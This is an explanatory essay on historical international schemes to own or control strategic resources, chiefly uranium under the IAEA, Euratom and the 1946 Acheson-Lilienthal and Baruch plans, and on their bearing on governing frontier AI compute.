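# International bodies that own or monopolise a strategic resource: precedents and their bearing on frontier compute

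## What powers can an international body hold over a resource?

Since the 1940s governments have several times proposed or created international organisations to own, or control the supply of, something they thought too dangerous or too valuable for states to manage alone. States set up such organisations by treaty and give them legal personality, meaning they can sign contracts, hold property and go to court in their own name. Their powers, actual or planned, vary a good deal. American planners in 1946 designed an Atomic Development Authority that would have owned the world's uranium. The European Coal and Steel Community regulated two industries without owning them. Euratom, the European nuclear community, has a supply agency with exclusive rights over nuclear fuel contracts. The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, and Intelsat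 and Inmarsat ran satellite systems for their member states. More recently, people working on AI governance have proposed a similar body for the hardware behind the most capable AI systems.

"International control" covers at least four powers, and a body can have any one of them without the others. Title is legal ownership of the resource. Custody is physical possession and guarding of it. Allocation authority is the power to decide who may obtain or use the resource, how much, and on what terms. Veto is the power of one member, or a small group of members, to block a decision of the body.

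### Uranium and compute

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Mills turn the mined ore into a concentrate, and a conversion plant turns that into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. Enrichment plants then spin the gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need about 3 to 5%, and a fuel factory turns the enriched uranium into powder and pellets for them. Anything under 20% counts as low-enriched uranium (LEU), while weapon designers want around 90%. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011) points out that no technological barrier separates enrichment for reactors from enrichment for weapons, so a country that can do the first has most of what it needs to do the second. Reactors also provide a second route to a bomb, because they turn some of their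 uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel. Treaties group plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium together as "special fissile material".

Frontier compute means the advanced AI chips, and the data centers that house them, that companies use to train and run the most capable AI systems. Each chip does many simple calculations in parallel and sits beside fast memory. A high-speed network links the servers that hold the chips, so that tens of thousands of chips or more can work on one model. The data center supplies power and cooling, and the largest sites need hundreds of megawatts. Training is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that sets a model's internal numbers from data; running the model means using those numbers to answer requests. Much the same hardware can do both, as well as ordinary scientific and commercial work. Computing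 does not use up a chip as a reactor uses up fuel, and a customer can rent a chip over a network from another continent.

### Ten tonnes in a warehouse

An international agency could own ten tonnes of low-enriched uranium, stored as hexafluoride. The host state, where the warehouse stands, would guard it. The agency's director would release uranium to any member state that meets three published conditions: its usual supplier has cut it off for political reasons, inspectors have found no diversion of its nuclear material, and it has paid. Any one of the nine member states on the agency's board could block a release by objecting.

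The case is partly real. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. For scale, Russia maintains a separate 120-tonne reserve at Angarsk in Siberia. Anton Khlopkov reports in Yudin's volume that Russia planned it as two fuel loads for a 1,000-megawatt reactor and that it was worth about $300 million in early 2011. By those figures, ten tonnes would be a sixth of one load and worth about $25 million.

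| Power | Holder in the example | What the holder can do | What the holder cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | The agency | Sell the uranium, pass ownership to a recipient, sue over it | Get it out of the warehouse |
| Custody | The host state | Open the gate or keep it shut | Lawfully sell or use the uranium |
| Allocation authority | The director | Approve a recipient and a quantity | Waive a condition or override an objection |
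| Veto | Each board member | Stop a release | Obtain uranium for itself or an ally |

Whether the IAEA or the host state owns the uranium makes no visible difference to how it is guarded from day to day, but it matters when the parties fall out or the arrangement ends. In a dispute, a host that keeps the IAEA's uranium is taking someone else's property, whereas a host that keeps its own is breaking a promise to deliver it. The host agreement in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) runs for renewable ten-year terms. If it ended, the IAEA would move its uranium out of the country, and Kazakhstan would pay for the move if its own breach had ended the agreement. At Angarsk, Russia owns the uranium until it delivers a shipment to the IAEA at the port of St Petersburg. Either side can end that agreement on a year's notice, and Russia keeps whatever is left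 in the store.

Title also brings liability, so a body may want to hold it only briefly. The IAEA insisted on becoming owner only at the port, so that it would not be liable for an accident on the way there, and it can transfer ownership to the receiving state immediately.

An international body can own property in a country only so far as its founding treaty and that country's law allow. The Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023) contain the standard United Nations wording: the organisation may acquire and dispose of land and goods, and its property is immune from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation "wherever located and by whomsoever held". The quoted words allow the organisation to keep its title when someone else holds the property. US law, as published by GovInfo, recognises the same capacity only to the extent consistent with an organisation's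 founding instrument. Some states grant less. Mexico's reservation to the UN convention, reproduced by the legal database vLex, denies the UN the right to acquire immovable property there because of the property rules in the Mexican constitution. Under the same terms, an agency could own uranium in Mexico but could not own the warehouse where it was stored.

When legal title fails, it is usually because the host ignores it. The host's own police, customs officers and courts have to enforce immunity from confiscation against their own government. The Kazakh agreement sends disputes to three arbitrators, and if one party will not appoint its arbitrator, the President of the International Court of Justice does so. The arbitrators can declare that the agency owns the resource, but they cannot force the host to hand it over.

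That suggests giving the agency custody as well as ownership, by replacing the host's guards with its own. The IAEA's Statute allows for this. The Agency may set up its own depots, its "staff" includes guards, and it must protect material in its possession against forcible seizure. It must also spread special fissile material around the world, so that no one country or region holds a large amount. With its own guards, the agency in the example could load the uranium onto trucks without asking the host's guards, but it would still need the host's roads and probably its export licences. A host government that wanted the uranium would have to overcome foreign guards instead of just giving its own guards an order. That would be more conspicuous and riskier, but a state with an army could still do it.

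The IAEA took less control in Kazakhstan. National authorities are responsible for physical security, and the IAEA may add locks, seals and monitoring equipment, which would let it detect that someone had opened a cylinder but not stop them. In a legal study in Yudin's volume, Zoryana Vovchok considers whether to make such a site extraterritorial, like an embassy. She notes that the land would still be the host's sovereign territory and the host would still have to protect it.

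Custody fails when the host state seizes the property, by force or by law. A host that is also the custodian already has physical control and lacks only the legal right to take the property. At the IAEA's store in Kazakhstan, the host can enter without the agency's consent for regulatory inspections and in emergencies, provided that the site operator records and reports each entry. This clause is sensible, since firefighters should not have to wait for permission, but a government looking for a pretext to seize the property could use it.

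Allocation authority raises a different problem, which is that it tends to become discriminatory. Suppose the director has ten tonnes of uranium and is no longer bound by the three conditions, and that one state asks for twelve tonnes and another for three. Under the rule for shortages in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the agency would share out supplies in proportion to orders, so the first state would get eight tonnes and the second two. A director with full discretion could instead give all ten to the first state because its government is friendly, or offer the second its three tonnes in return for a vote somewhere else. Fixed conditions reduce this danger but do not remove it, because whoever drafts them can write them so that certain states never qualify.

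Allocation also fails when users bypass the body and get the resource elsewhere. The director has power only over states that need his ten tonnes. Euratom's founders accepted limited bypass from the start. If the supply agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessive prices, users may contract directly with suppliers outside the Community for a year, or longer if the situation continues.

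The Euratom treaty also shows most clearly that different parties can hold these powers. Where the Community owns special fissile material, the supply agency, which handles contracts, acquires only the right to use and consume it, and the producer keeps possession of it. The European Commission can overrule the agency. The treaty calls this a "veto", but the Commission holds it as the agency's supervisor, and it differs from one member state's power to block the others.

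Suppose each of the nine governments on the board can veto a release. If each had a one in ten chance of objecting, independently of the others, a release would go through about 39% of the time (0.9 to the ninth power). If it took five objections to block, fewer than one release in a thousand would fail. Real governments object in blocs, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that single-member vetoes can block most releases even when each member seldom objects. The IAEA's Board decides most questions by simple majority, with one vote per member, and no member has a legal veto.

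A body can also leave its board out of release decisions. At Angarsk, the IAEA's Director General can order a release without approval from the Board or Russia. Khlopkov explains that this is because the Board may include the states that cut off the applicant's fuel, and they might try to block the replacement. The drawback is that nobody can stop a release if the Director General misjudges the case, or if evidence of a weapons programme turns up a week after the last inspection report. A state can hold a veto even if it has no uranium, no warehouse and no staff in the agency.

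### Monopoly in law and monopoly in fact

An international body can have a monopoly in law, where a rule reserves an activity to it, or a monopoly in fact, where nobody else can carry out the activity, whatever the rules are. Euratom's supply agency has a monopoly in law because it holds the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for nuclear materials from inside or outside the Community. It also has a right of option, which means producers must offer it their output before selling to anyone else.

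If the charter of the agency with ten tonnes contained the same exclusive right, its members would have to buy all their enriched uranium through it. Commercial enrichment companies would still have far more to sell, and a member could get fuel from them directly, though it would face a legal complaint. If the charter had no such clause but every commercial supplier refused to sell to one particular country, the agency would be that country's only source. It would then have a monopoly in practice, even though no treaty had granted one. The market for advanced AI chips is closer to this second case. Few companies can design or manufacture them, because of the cost and know-how required, and no treaty reserves the work to them.

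A legal monopoly can be useful even if others are able to break it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American plan of 1946, proposed that one body hold title, custody and allocation authority. Any uranium mine it did not run would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to work out what the miners intended. They would still have to find the mine, and governments would have to be willing to act.

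### Abuse, paralysis and trust

Abuse here means using a power over the resource for a purpose other than the one for which the members granted it. It takes two forms, which need different remedies. The body itself can commit the abuse, for example if its director refuses uranium to a qualified state until that state changes its foreign policy. The IAEA's Statute addresses this by forbidding the Agency to attach political, economic or military conditions that are incompatible with the Statute. A powerful member can also act through the body, by telling its nationals on the staff to lose an application or by vetoing a release to hurt a rival. The Statute bars staff from taking outside instructions and bars members from trying to influence them. A veto cast out of spite may be legal and still be abuse in this sense. The two remedies also conflict, because the better a director is insulated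 from governments, the fewer people can restrain a bad one.

A body is paralysed when it cannot take a decision within its powers in time for the decision to matter. A board that debates for two years while the applicant's reactor runs out of fuel is paralysed, even if it eventually votes yes. Refusing an applicant because it failed an inspection does not count as paralysis, since a refusal is a decision.

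Trust means the willingness of states to depend on the body when they have some alternative. It shows more in what governments do than in what they say. A state that trusts the agency can do without its own enrichment plant, and building one anyway shows a lack of trust, even if the state praises the agency. Johan Rautenbach, the IAEA's Legal Adviser, said in 2006 that a state which supplies material to the Agency takes on some degree of commitment under the Statute to equal access for all members, and cannot easily change that commitment for political or other reasons connected with the recipient. Besides this legal obligation, a cautious buyer would want to know who controls physical access to the material.

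Suppliers and neighbours also have to trust the body, but their worry is that the uranium will end up in a weapon. A rule that no board member can stop a release reassures the state waiting for fuel, but it may alarm a neighbouring country, which loses its only chance to object.

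## Why did the 1946 planners want to own uranium rather than inspect it?

In the winter after Hiroshima, American officials had to work out how to let other countries use uranium for power but not for bombs. The United States, Britain and Canada had declared in November 1945 that there could be no adequate defence against atomic weapons, and that no single nation could keep a monopoly on them. The United Nations was setting up a commission on atomic energy, and American officials needed a proposal for it. In January 1946 the Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave the detailed work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto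 and General Electric.

They worked for about seven weeks and toured the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos. On 16 March they finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The State Department published it as a basis for discussion, not as official policy.

### The trouble with inspectors

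The consultants began by trying to design an inspection system. Under the obvious scheme, nations would keep their own mines, plants and reactors, promise not to make bombs, and let international inspectors in. But peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps, from the mine to the enrichment plant. An inspector in a lawful enrichment plant would see only lawful activity. He would need to know what the government intends to do with the product next year, which he cannot measure.

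Barnard and colleagues also cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, the kind that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge by pushing gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would want the job, which offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They expected residents to resent prying foreigners, in America as much as anywhere, and some officials to bribe or threaten the inspectors. People who did nothing but inspect would also fall behind the science, and so could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

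The consultants thought rivalry between nations would defeat an inspection system, even though more money and better-paid inspectors might fix some of its problems. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to start a secret weapons programme, and a large civil nuclear industry gives it the means. The consultants concluded unanimously that promises backed only by inspection offered no prospect of security.

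If only an international body may mine uranium, inspectors can treat anyone else's mine as a violation without having to establish what the ore is for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called this a "red light" and applied the same reasoning to reactors that make plutonium. A cheat would also have to hide every operation from the mine through the refinery and the separation plant to the bomb works, because discovery of any one would expose him. The method works only if outsiders can recognise a forbidden operation on sight, and it is not obvious that they could do so with chips in an ordinary data center.

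Ownership also requires a material that the owner can monopolise. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that uranium is the only substance found in nature in significant quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process, so the report recommends controlling thorium too in case some uranium escapes control. The report claims only that these facts will hold for the next decade or two.

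The consultants wrote that uranium was fairly abundant and that prospectors would find many new sources, but that high concentrations occurred only under special geological conditions. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes, slightly overstates this view when it attributes the confidence about mining to a belief that uranium was extremely scarce. If rich ore is more common than the consultants thought, a private mine is still a violation, but the international body has far more ground to survey and more owners to buy out.

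The consultants' second argument for ownership was about competence. A body that ran mines and reactors would employ people who knew the latest methods and notice a new route to the bomb sooner than a police force would. It could also choose plant designs that were easy to audit, and leave a deposit unmined if its output would be hard to track.

Governments later chose inspection, which the consultants had rejected. Nuclear Policy 101 says that the present rules allow states to enrich uranium, separate plutonium and run any kind of reactor, and that the system relies on inspection to catch diversion. This does not show that the consultants were wrong. They had argued that inspection could not protect honest governments from one that cheated, and had not predicted that every inspected government would cheat.

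The consultants' premise about war is easier to dispute. They assumed a surprise atomic attack would be decisive, which made even a small chance of evasion intolerable. The economist Jacob Viner questioned this as early as November 1945, arguing that a country whose bombs survive the first strike can hit back, and that fear of this may deter the attacker. If he was right, a country that evaded the controls would gain less than the consultants feared, and a looser system might have been enough.

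### What the Atomic Development Authority would own

The consultants proposed giving the dangerous work to a new UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, and leaving the rest to states and companies. They counted an activity as dangerous if it obtained the raw material, produced plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quality and quantity, or made these into weapons. An activity also counted if a small alteration to the plant would let it do any of these.

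| Activity | Owner and operator | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium deposits, mines and refineries | The Authority, which could lease deposits instead of buying them | No one else may mine or refine |
| Stockpiles of ore and fissile material | The Authority | Kept small and spread among nations |
| Enrichment plants, plutonium-making reactors and plants that extract the plutonium | The Authority | No one else may build them |
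| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | No one else may do it |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel | States or companies | Licence, design review and frequent visits; fuel on lease |
| Small reactors for research and for making isotopes | States or companies | Licence and light inspection; fuel on lease |
| Radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | No limits on grounds of safety |

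Ownership and custody of the fuel would be split only at licensed reactors, where the state or company would hold the fuel and run the reactor while the Authority kept title to the fuel. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, this ownership has a practical use, because the lease would give the Authority's engineers a right to enter the building. They would come mainly to advise on running the plant, and would see at least as much as an inspector would. The Authority would also check designs in advance, for example to ensure that a licensed power reactor had no place to insert extra uranium or thorium, which the reactor could turn into bomb material.

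The Authority would still do some inspection outside the licensed sites, mostly geological surveys for unreported ore. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might ask the state to let the Authority in. The consultants suggested exploring this idea but did not describe what would happen if the state refused.

The Authority would also have been a very large electricity producer, because its plutonium reactors would give off heat as a by-product. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt from a licensed reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor making the fuel, so roughly half of the world's atomic power would come from an international monopoly. The Authority would decide on strategic grounds which countries hosted its own plants, and would hand over the electricity or steam at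 the plant for the host to distribute. Licensed power plants could go to the highest bidders, which would tend to be countries short of coal, oil and water power.

### Denaturing

The licensed power reactors depended on denaturing, which means mixing a fissile isotope with another isotope of the same element so that it still works as reactor fuel but does not readily make an explosive. For uranium-235 the diluent is uranium-238, and the product is now called low-enriched uranium. For plutonium the diluents are plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, which build up in fuel that stays in a reactor for a long time. Isotopes of one element behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry cannot remove a denaturant, and a government that wanted the pure material back would need something like an enrichment plant. The consultants thought it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one diverted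 power reactor into a small number of weapons.

Denaturing decided how much the Authority could leave to others. If denatured fuel could make bombs, either states would get bomb material along with their power reactors, or the Authority would have to run all the power reactors itself, raising its share of atomic power from half to nearly everything. Time magazine went too far in calling denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report, because the ban on national mines and enrichment plants would have made sense without it.

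On 9 April, within two weeks of publication, the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve scientists and engineers from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, two of the five consultants. They corrected the claim, saying that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself and that in some cases it would only make a bomb much less effective. They estimated that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plants already existed, it would take some months, so nobody should count on even a year without reasonable assurance that there were none. Denaturing would therefore provide a long delay only if the ban on national enrichment plants was already working. The signatories still expected it to help as one part of the plan.

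Plutonium turned out to be the weaker case. Plutonium-240 gives off stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the bomb has fully compressed its core. The bomb then blows apart early, with much less force. This was a serious problem for designs as simple as the Nagasaki bomb. According to Nuclear Policy 101, several of the report's scientific advisers already knew of designs that might get round it, and American tests proved those designs in the late 1940s.

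In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which has a high share of these isotopes. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* reports that the test succeeded, with a yield of less than 20 kilotons. The National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* finds more generally that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used to make a nuclear weapon, though not all are equally convenient or efficient.

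Some specialists dispute how much the 1962 test proves. Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...?*, points out that the government has released only a few facts about it, and these have caused more controversy than they settled. Alexander DeVolpi considers the worry about reactor-grade plutonium unjustified and the official account of the yield evasive. The argument is largely about how good a weapon such plutonium would make. The 1946 plan depended on the stronger claim that a government holding denatured plutonium would be years away from any useful bomb. On the published evidence, that claim was probably false.

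The case for denatured uranium has held up better, because the uranium must still be enriched before it can be used in a bomb. But a state running a licensed uranium reactor would still produce some plutonium in its spent fuel.

### Strategic balance

The consultants did not expect the Authority to be able to defend its property. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that no force could protect a plant from the "overwhelming power" of the nation around it, and that a UN guard would be little more than a token. The consultants proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations according to a plan written into the charter, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs.

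The planners also relied on delay. They estimated that a country that seized the plants would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to significantly influence a war, though it might build a first bomb sooner. To preserve this delay, the Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material as small as was economical, store as much of it as possible in denatured form, and design its plants to be hard to convert.

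Nuclear Policy 101 interprets the plan as relying on the other countries to use that year to declare war on the offender and, if necessary, to arm themselves by taking over the Authority's plants in their own regions. The consultants were less blunt, and wrote mostly of "all possible measures of defense". But in their chapter on the transition, they said a warning would give the United States time to prepare for atomic war "if we take over the available facilities".

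### An illustration of seizure

The figures in this example are invented to show how the shares matter. Suppose the Authority's plants stand in four regions and could together make 100 bombs a year after conversion to military use. Conversion takes twelve months, and the plants make no bombs until it is complete. Region A seizes its plants and begins converting them. The other three regions take two months to agree on what has happened, then do the same with theirs.

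| | Each region holds 25% | A holds 60%, the others 13.3% each |
|---|---|---|
| A's bombs at month 14, when the others have none | 4 | 10 |
| A's bombs at month 24 | 25 | 60 |
| Bombs in each other region at month 24 | 21 | 11 |
| Bombs in the other three together at month 24 | 62 | 33 |
| Month when the other three together draw level with A | 15 | Never |

With equal shares, A gets a two-month monopoly and about four bombs. But the other three catch up a month later, and from then on they build three bombs for every one A builds. This assumes the three stay together. If one of them sides with A, the two camps build at the same rate.

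When A holds 60%, speed does not help the others. Even if they seized their plants on the same day as A, they would build 40 bombs a year against its 60. Their only good chance is to stop A with conventional forces during the first twelve months, before anyone has a bomb.

Both columns depend on the twelve-month delay. If each region also stored enough usable plutonium for ten bombs, and a government could assemble them in one month, Region A would have ten bombs at the end of the first month and the others would have none until the end of the third, even with equal shares. Nuclear Policy 101 points out that a government could put such material into a ready-made device in days or hours. The mistake about denatured plutonium therefore also weakened the strategic balance, because stocks that the consultants would have considered safe could have shortened the delay.

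The plan would also have started from an unequal position. In 1946 the United States had all the bombs, and all its large plants were on its own territory. Under the schedule in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority would first take control of raw materials around the world, while the American plants stayed in place and could keep operating. The report advised the American government that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during these years. Acheson's committee added that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs at the outset. Other governments would therefore have had to give up control of their uranium first and wait for a more equal position. When Bernard Baruch took the plan to the United Nations, he added stricter terms on punishment, and the Soviet Union refused it.

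### Centralisation and accountability

The consultants were uneasy about the Authority's size. They wrote that too much centralisation "might make the price of security seem too high", and that the Authority should have no exclusive rights beyond those that security required. For example, its reactors could have supplied all the isotopes for medicine and industry, but the consultants wanted states and companies to make and purify them where this was safe, partly to stop the Authority from growing. They also wanted outside experts to take part in the dangerous work, so that the Authority's staff would not be the only people who understood it.

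The consultants suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, supervise the Authority by reviewing its spending and conducting investigations, much as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget supervised American agencies. Governments would also learn what the Authority was doing from their nationals on its staff and from daily dealings over licences. The consultants thought any difficulties could be overcome, but they left the details to whoever wrote the charter.

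Several of those details would have given the Authority a great deal of power over its members. It would have to decide which mines to run when there was more ore than anyone needed, what to pay for the deposits it took over, and what to charge for electricity. The line between safe and dangerous activities would also move as knowledge advanced, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* requires the Authority to keep re-examining it. A country might build its power supply on licensed reactors and then learn that the Authority now considered them dangerous. The consultants asked how anyone could withdraw permission for an activity already in use, and whether the member states, a UN organ or the Authority's own officials should decide, but they did not choose among the three.

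Weapons research was the most awkward part of the plan. The consultants gave the Authority the sole right to study atomic explosives, arguing that it could not recognise new dangers if it did not understand them. One organisation would then have employed the leading bomb designers and owned all the plants and material they needed. The consultants had a fairly detailed answer to a host state seizing a plant, but only a sketch of how to oversee the Authority if its own leaders went wrong. The best protection against such leaders would probably have been the weakness that worried the consultants about host states, which could have taken back the plants because they would have stood on national territory behind a token guard.

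## Why was the Atomic Development Authority never created?

The Authority could work only if the Soviet Union joined, since a monopoly that excluded it would not have controlled the country that most worried the Americans. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council members and Canada, to draft proposals. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to represent the United States and gave him the power to make policy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, attribute the choice largely to Baruch's standing with Congress and conservatives, and say that Truman soon regretted it.

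### What Baruch changed

Baruch took most of his 14 June speech to the Commission (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, including the Authority's monopoly on dangerous work.

Baruch loosened the ownership terms, asking for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities where the consultants had wanted ownership. Under his wording, a state or company could keep title to an enrichment plant while the Authority ran it, although the Authority would have to own the product. He also wanted to interfere as little as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret the plan as handing mining and refining to private industry, but the speech is vaguer. It puts uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion" and leaves the form of control to depend on the deposit.

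Baruch was much stricter about punishment than the consultants, who had relied on strategic balance. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences, including possession of a bomb, separation of bomb material, and seizure of a plant that the Authority owned or licensed. He thought a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for a long debate. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto sanctions, but Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the atomic treaty. He did not explain who would punish a great power, or how the others could do it without a war.

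The United States would stop making atomic bombs, and dispose of those it had, only after governments had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. One of the Authority's first tasks, however, would be to collect complete information on the world's uranium and thorium.

### Gromyko's reply

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed a convention banning the production, storage and use of atomic weapons. Governments would destroy their stocks within three months of the convention taking effect and pass laws punishing violators within six, deadlines he later restated in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Zaidi and Dafoe add that he wanted two committees under the Security Council, one to exchange scientific information and one to make sure states kept the agreement.

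| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium | Authority owns or leases the deposits and runs the mines | Authority has "dominion", in a form that varies with the deposit | States keep them |
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority manages or owns them, and owns the product | States keep them |
| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, with no date | Given up once controls and punishments work | Destroyed within three months |
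| Punishment | No fixed penalties | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National laws, with the Council's veto intact |

Gromyko wanted the ban first because he expected a full control system to take a long time to design, even if the talks went well. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he complained that the Americans had wasted eight months by making the ban wait for their own proposals, and had kept making bombs in the meantime. He pointed out that governments had managed to ban gas and bacteriological warfare. He later argued that the risk of cheating was no objection, because any treaty carries that risk.

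The ban on poison gas was a weak precedent for Gromyko's proposal. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only the use of gas, and governments kept stocks of it to retaliate with, whereas Gromyko was asking the United States to destroy its atomic bombs. Baruch had already said in his speech that simple renunciation had failed before and that nobody would have faith in it.

The order of steps mattered because either side could withdraw partway through. If the American plan collapsed after the survey of raw materials, the United States would have its bombs, its plants and a list of Soviet uranium deposits, while the Soviet Union would have gained very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States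 wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

If the Soviet version collapsed after three months, the United States would have no bombs, although it would still have the plants and people to make more. No inspector could yet tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own, and the Soviet army would still outnumber the Western forces in Europe.

### Three reports and a veto

The Commission backed the American approach by large majorities in three reports.

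| Report | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, December 1946 | 10 | None | Soviet Union, Poland |
| Second, September 1947 | 10 | Soviet Union | Poland |
| Third, May 1948 | 9 | Soviet Union, Ukraine | None |

The Commission could only make recommendations, and no member had a legal veto in it. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so the two abstentions in 1946 amounted to a refusal.

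Baruch submitted draft recommendations for the first report on 5 December, and Gromyko sent the text to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). The draft called for a single control system that would come into force only when every country whose participation it needed had ratified the treaty. The Commission would decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. That would have been awkward for the Soviet Union, which had one reliable ally on the Commission, because the Commission would have decided when the Americans should disarm.

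Under the more detailed plan in the second report, the agency would own uranium and thorium from the moment they were mined, along with the fuel made from them, and would hold all of it in trust for the member states. It would also own and run the plants that handled dangerous quantities of fuel, but mines could stay in national or private hands under licence. The treaty would set rules for how much each country mined and how plants and stockpiles were shared among nations, so the agency's staff could not settle these questions as they liked.

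Under the majority plan, the agency would have owned the nuclear material and had custody of the most dangerous part of it, but the treaty would have set much of the allocation. This sensibly addressed the worry that the agency might favour friendly governments, but it also meant that governments had to agree on the shares before the agency could start work.

By the third report, the majority had concluded that the talks were at an impasse and recommended suspending them. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the three reports. The General Assembly approved the majority plan that November, but it could not force any country to join.

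### The Soviet objections

Gromyko expected a Western majority to run the agency, citing the Soviet Union's experience in the General Assembly and other UN bodies. He told the UN Security Council in June 1948 that the agency would be an "obedient tool" of American industrialists and financiers, and that simple majorities would vote for sanctions at American dictation. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, had reached much the same view in 1946. The Commission's own votes showed that Gromyko was right about the majority, though his language about financiers was propaganda. Writing the shares into the treaty would have limited the damage a hostile majority could do, but that majority would still have controlled the licences and the findings of guilt.

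The Soviet Union also objected to the agency's power over its economy, since the agency could refuse a country permission to build an atomic plant. Gromyko said his government would not put any branch of its economy under foreign control. Andrei Vyshinsky, another Soviet delegate, thought the agency could "very easily paralyse the development of many countries," according to an official New Zealand account of the Assembly debate (National Library of New Zealand).

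General McNaughton for Canada and Hector McNeil for Britain replied that all international collaboration involves giving up some sovereign rights. "If we are going to shy at that," McNeil said, "we might as well shut up shop." They added that countries like Canada and the United States would contribute the most but still believed international development would bring the fullest benefits. Their argument was fair but incomplete, because Canada and the United States, unlike the Soviet Union, could expect to be on the winning side when the agency voted.

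Vyshinsky also said that inspectors would give American commanders a complete map of military targets in the Soviet Union. This fear was reasonable. Zaidi and Dafoe report that American planners in the late 1940s had immense difficulty choosing targets because they knew so little about where Soviet facilities were. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. An inspection system thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have ended the secrecy that was one of the Soviet Union's few protections.

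Vyshinsky's position is hard to reconcile with his own government's plan of 11 June 1947, which proposed inspection. An international commission would have periodically visited mines and atomic plants, checked stocks, demanded data from governments and investigated suspected violations. According to the UN Security Council's record, Gromyko claimed that nobody objected to the substance of this plan, only to its omission of international ownership of plants, international management, and licensing. Inspectors under this plan would also have learned where the plants were. Either Moscow thought the veto and the narrower mandate would keep the inspectors under control, or it did not expect the plan to come into force.

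The last Soviet objection was to losing the veto. Gromyko argued in the UN Security Council that under the Charter only the Council could impose sanctions, and only if all five permanent members agreed. He said that dropping this rule would treat the great powers as the most likely violators from the start. He accepted that the control body could make routine decisions, including those on inspection, by majority vote. Baruch answered that a treaty would be useless if a country could sign it voluntarily, break it, and then veto its own punishment.

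### Quotas instead of ownership

Vyshinsky proposed, as an alternative, a quota system for sharing raw materials and atomic fuel among countries. It would have separated allocation from ownership, since states would keep their uranium but accept limits on how much they could have. He said this would break the deadlock.

In private, the offer was conditional on a ban on atomic weapons. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a University of Maryland collection of Soviet documents, includes a draft directive to the delegation from November 1948, which states that quotas were of no use without such a ban. The ban therefore came first again, as it had in June 1946. A quota on material that states own and hold would also have depended on inspection, which the consultants of 1946 had rejected.

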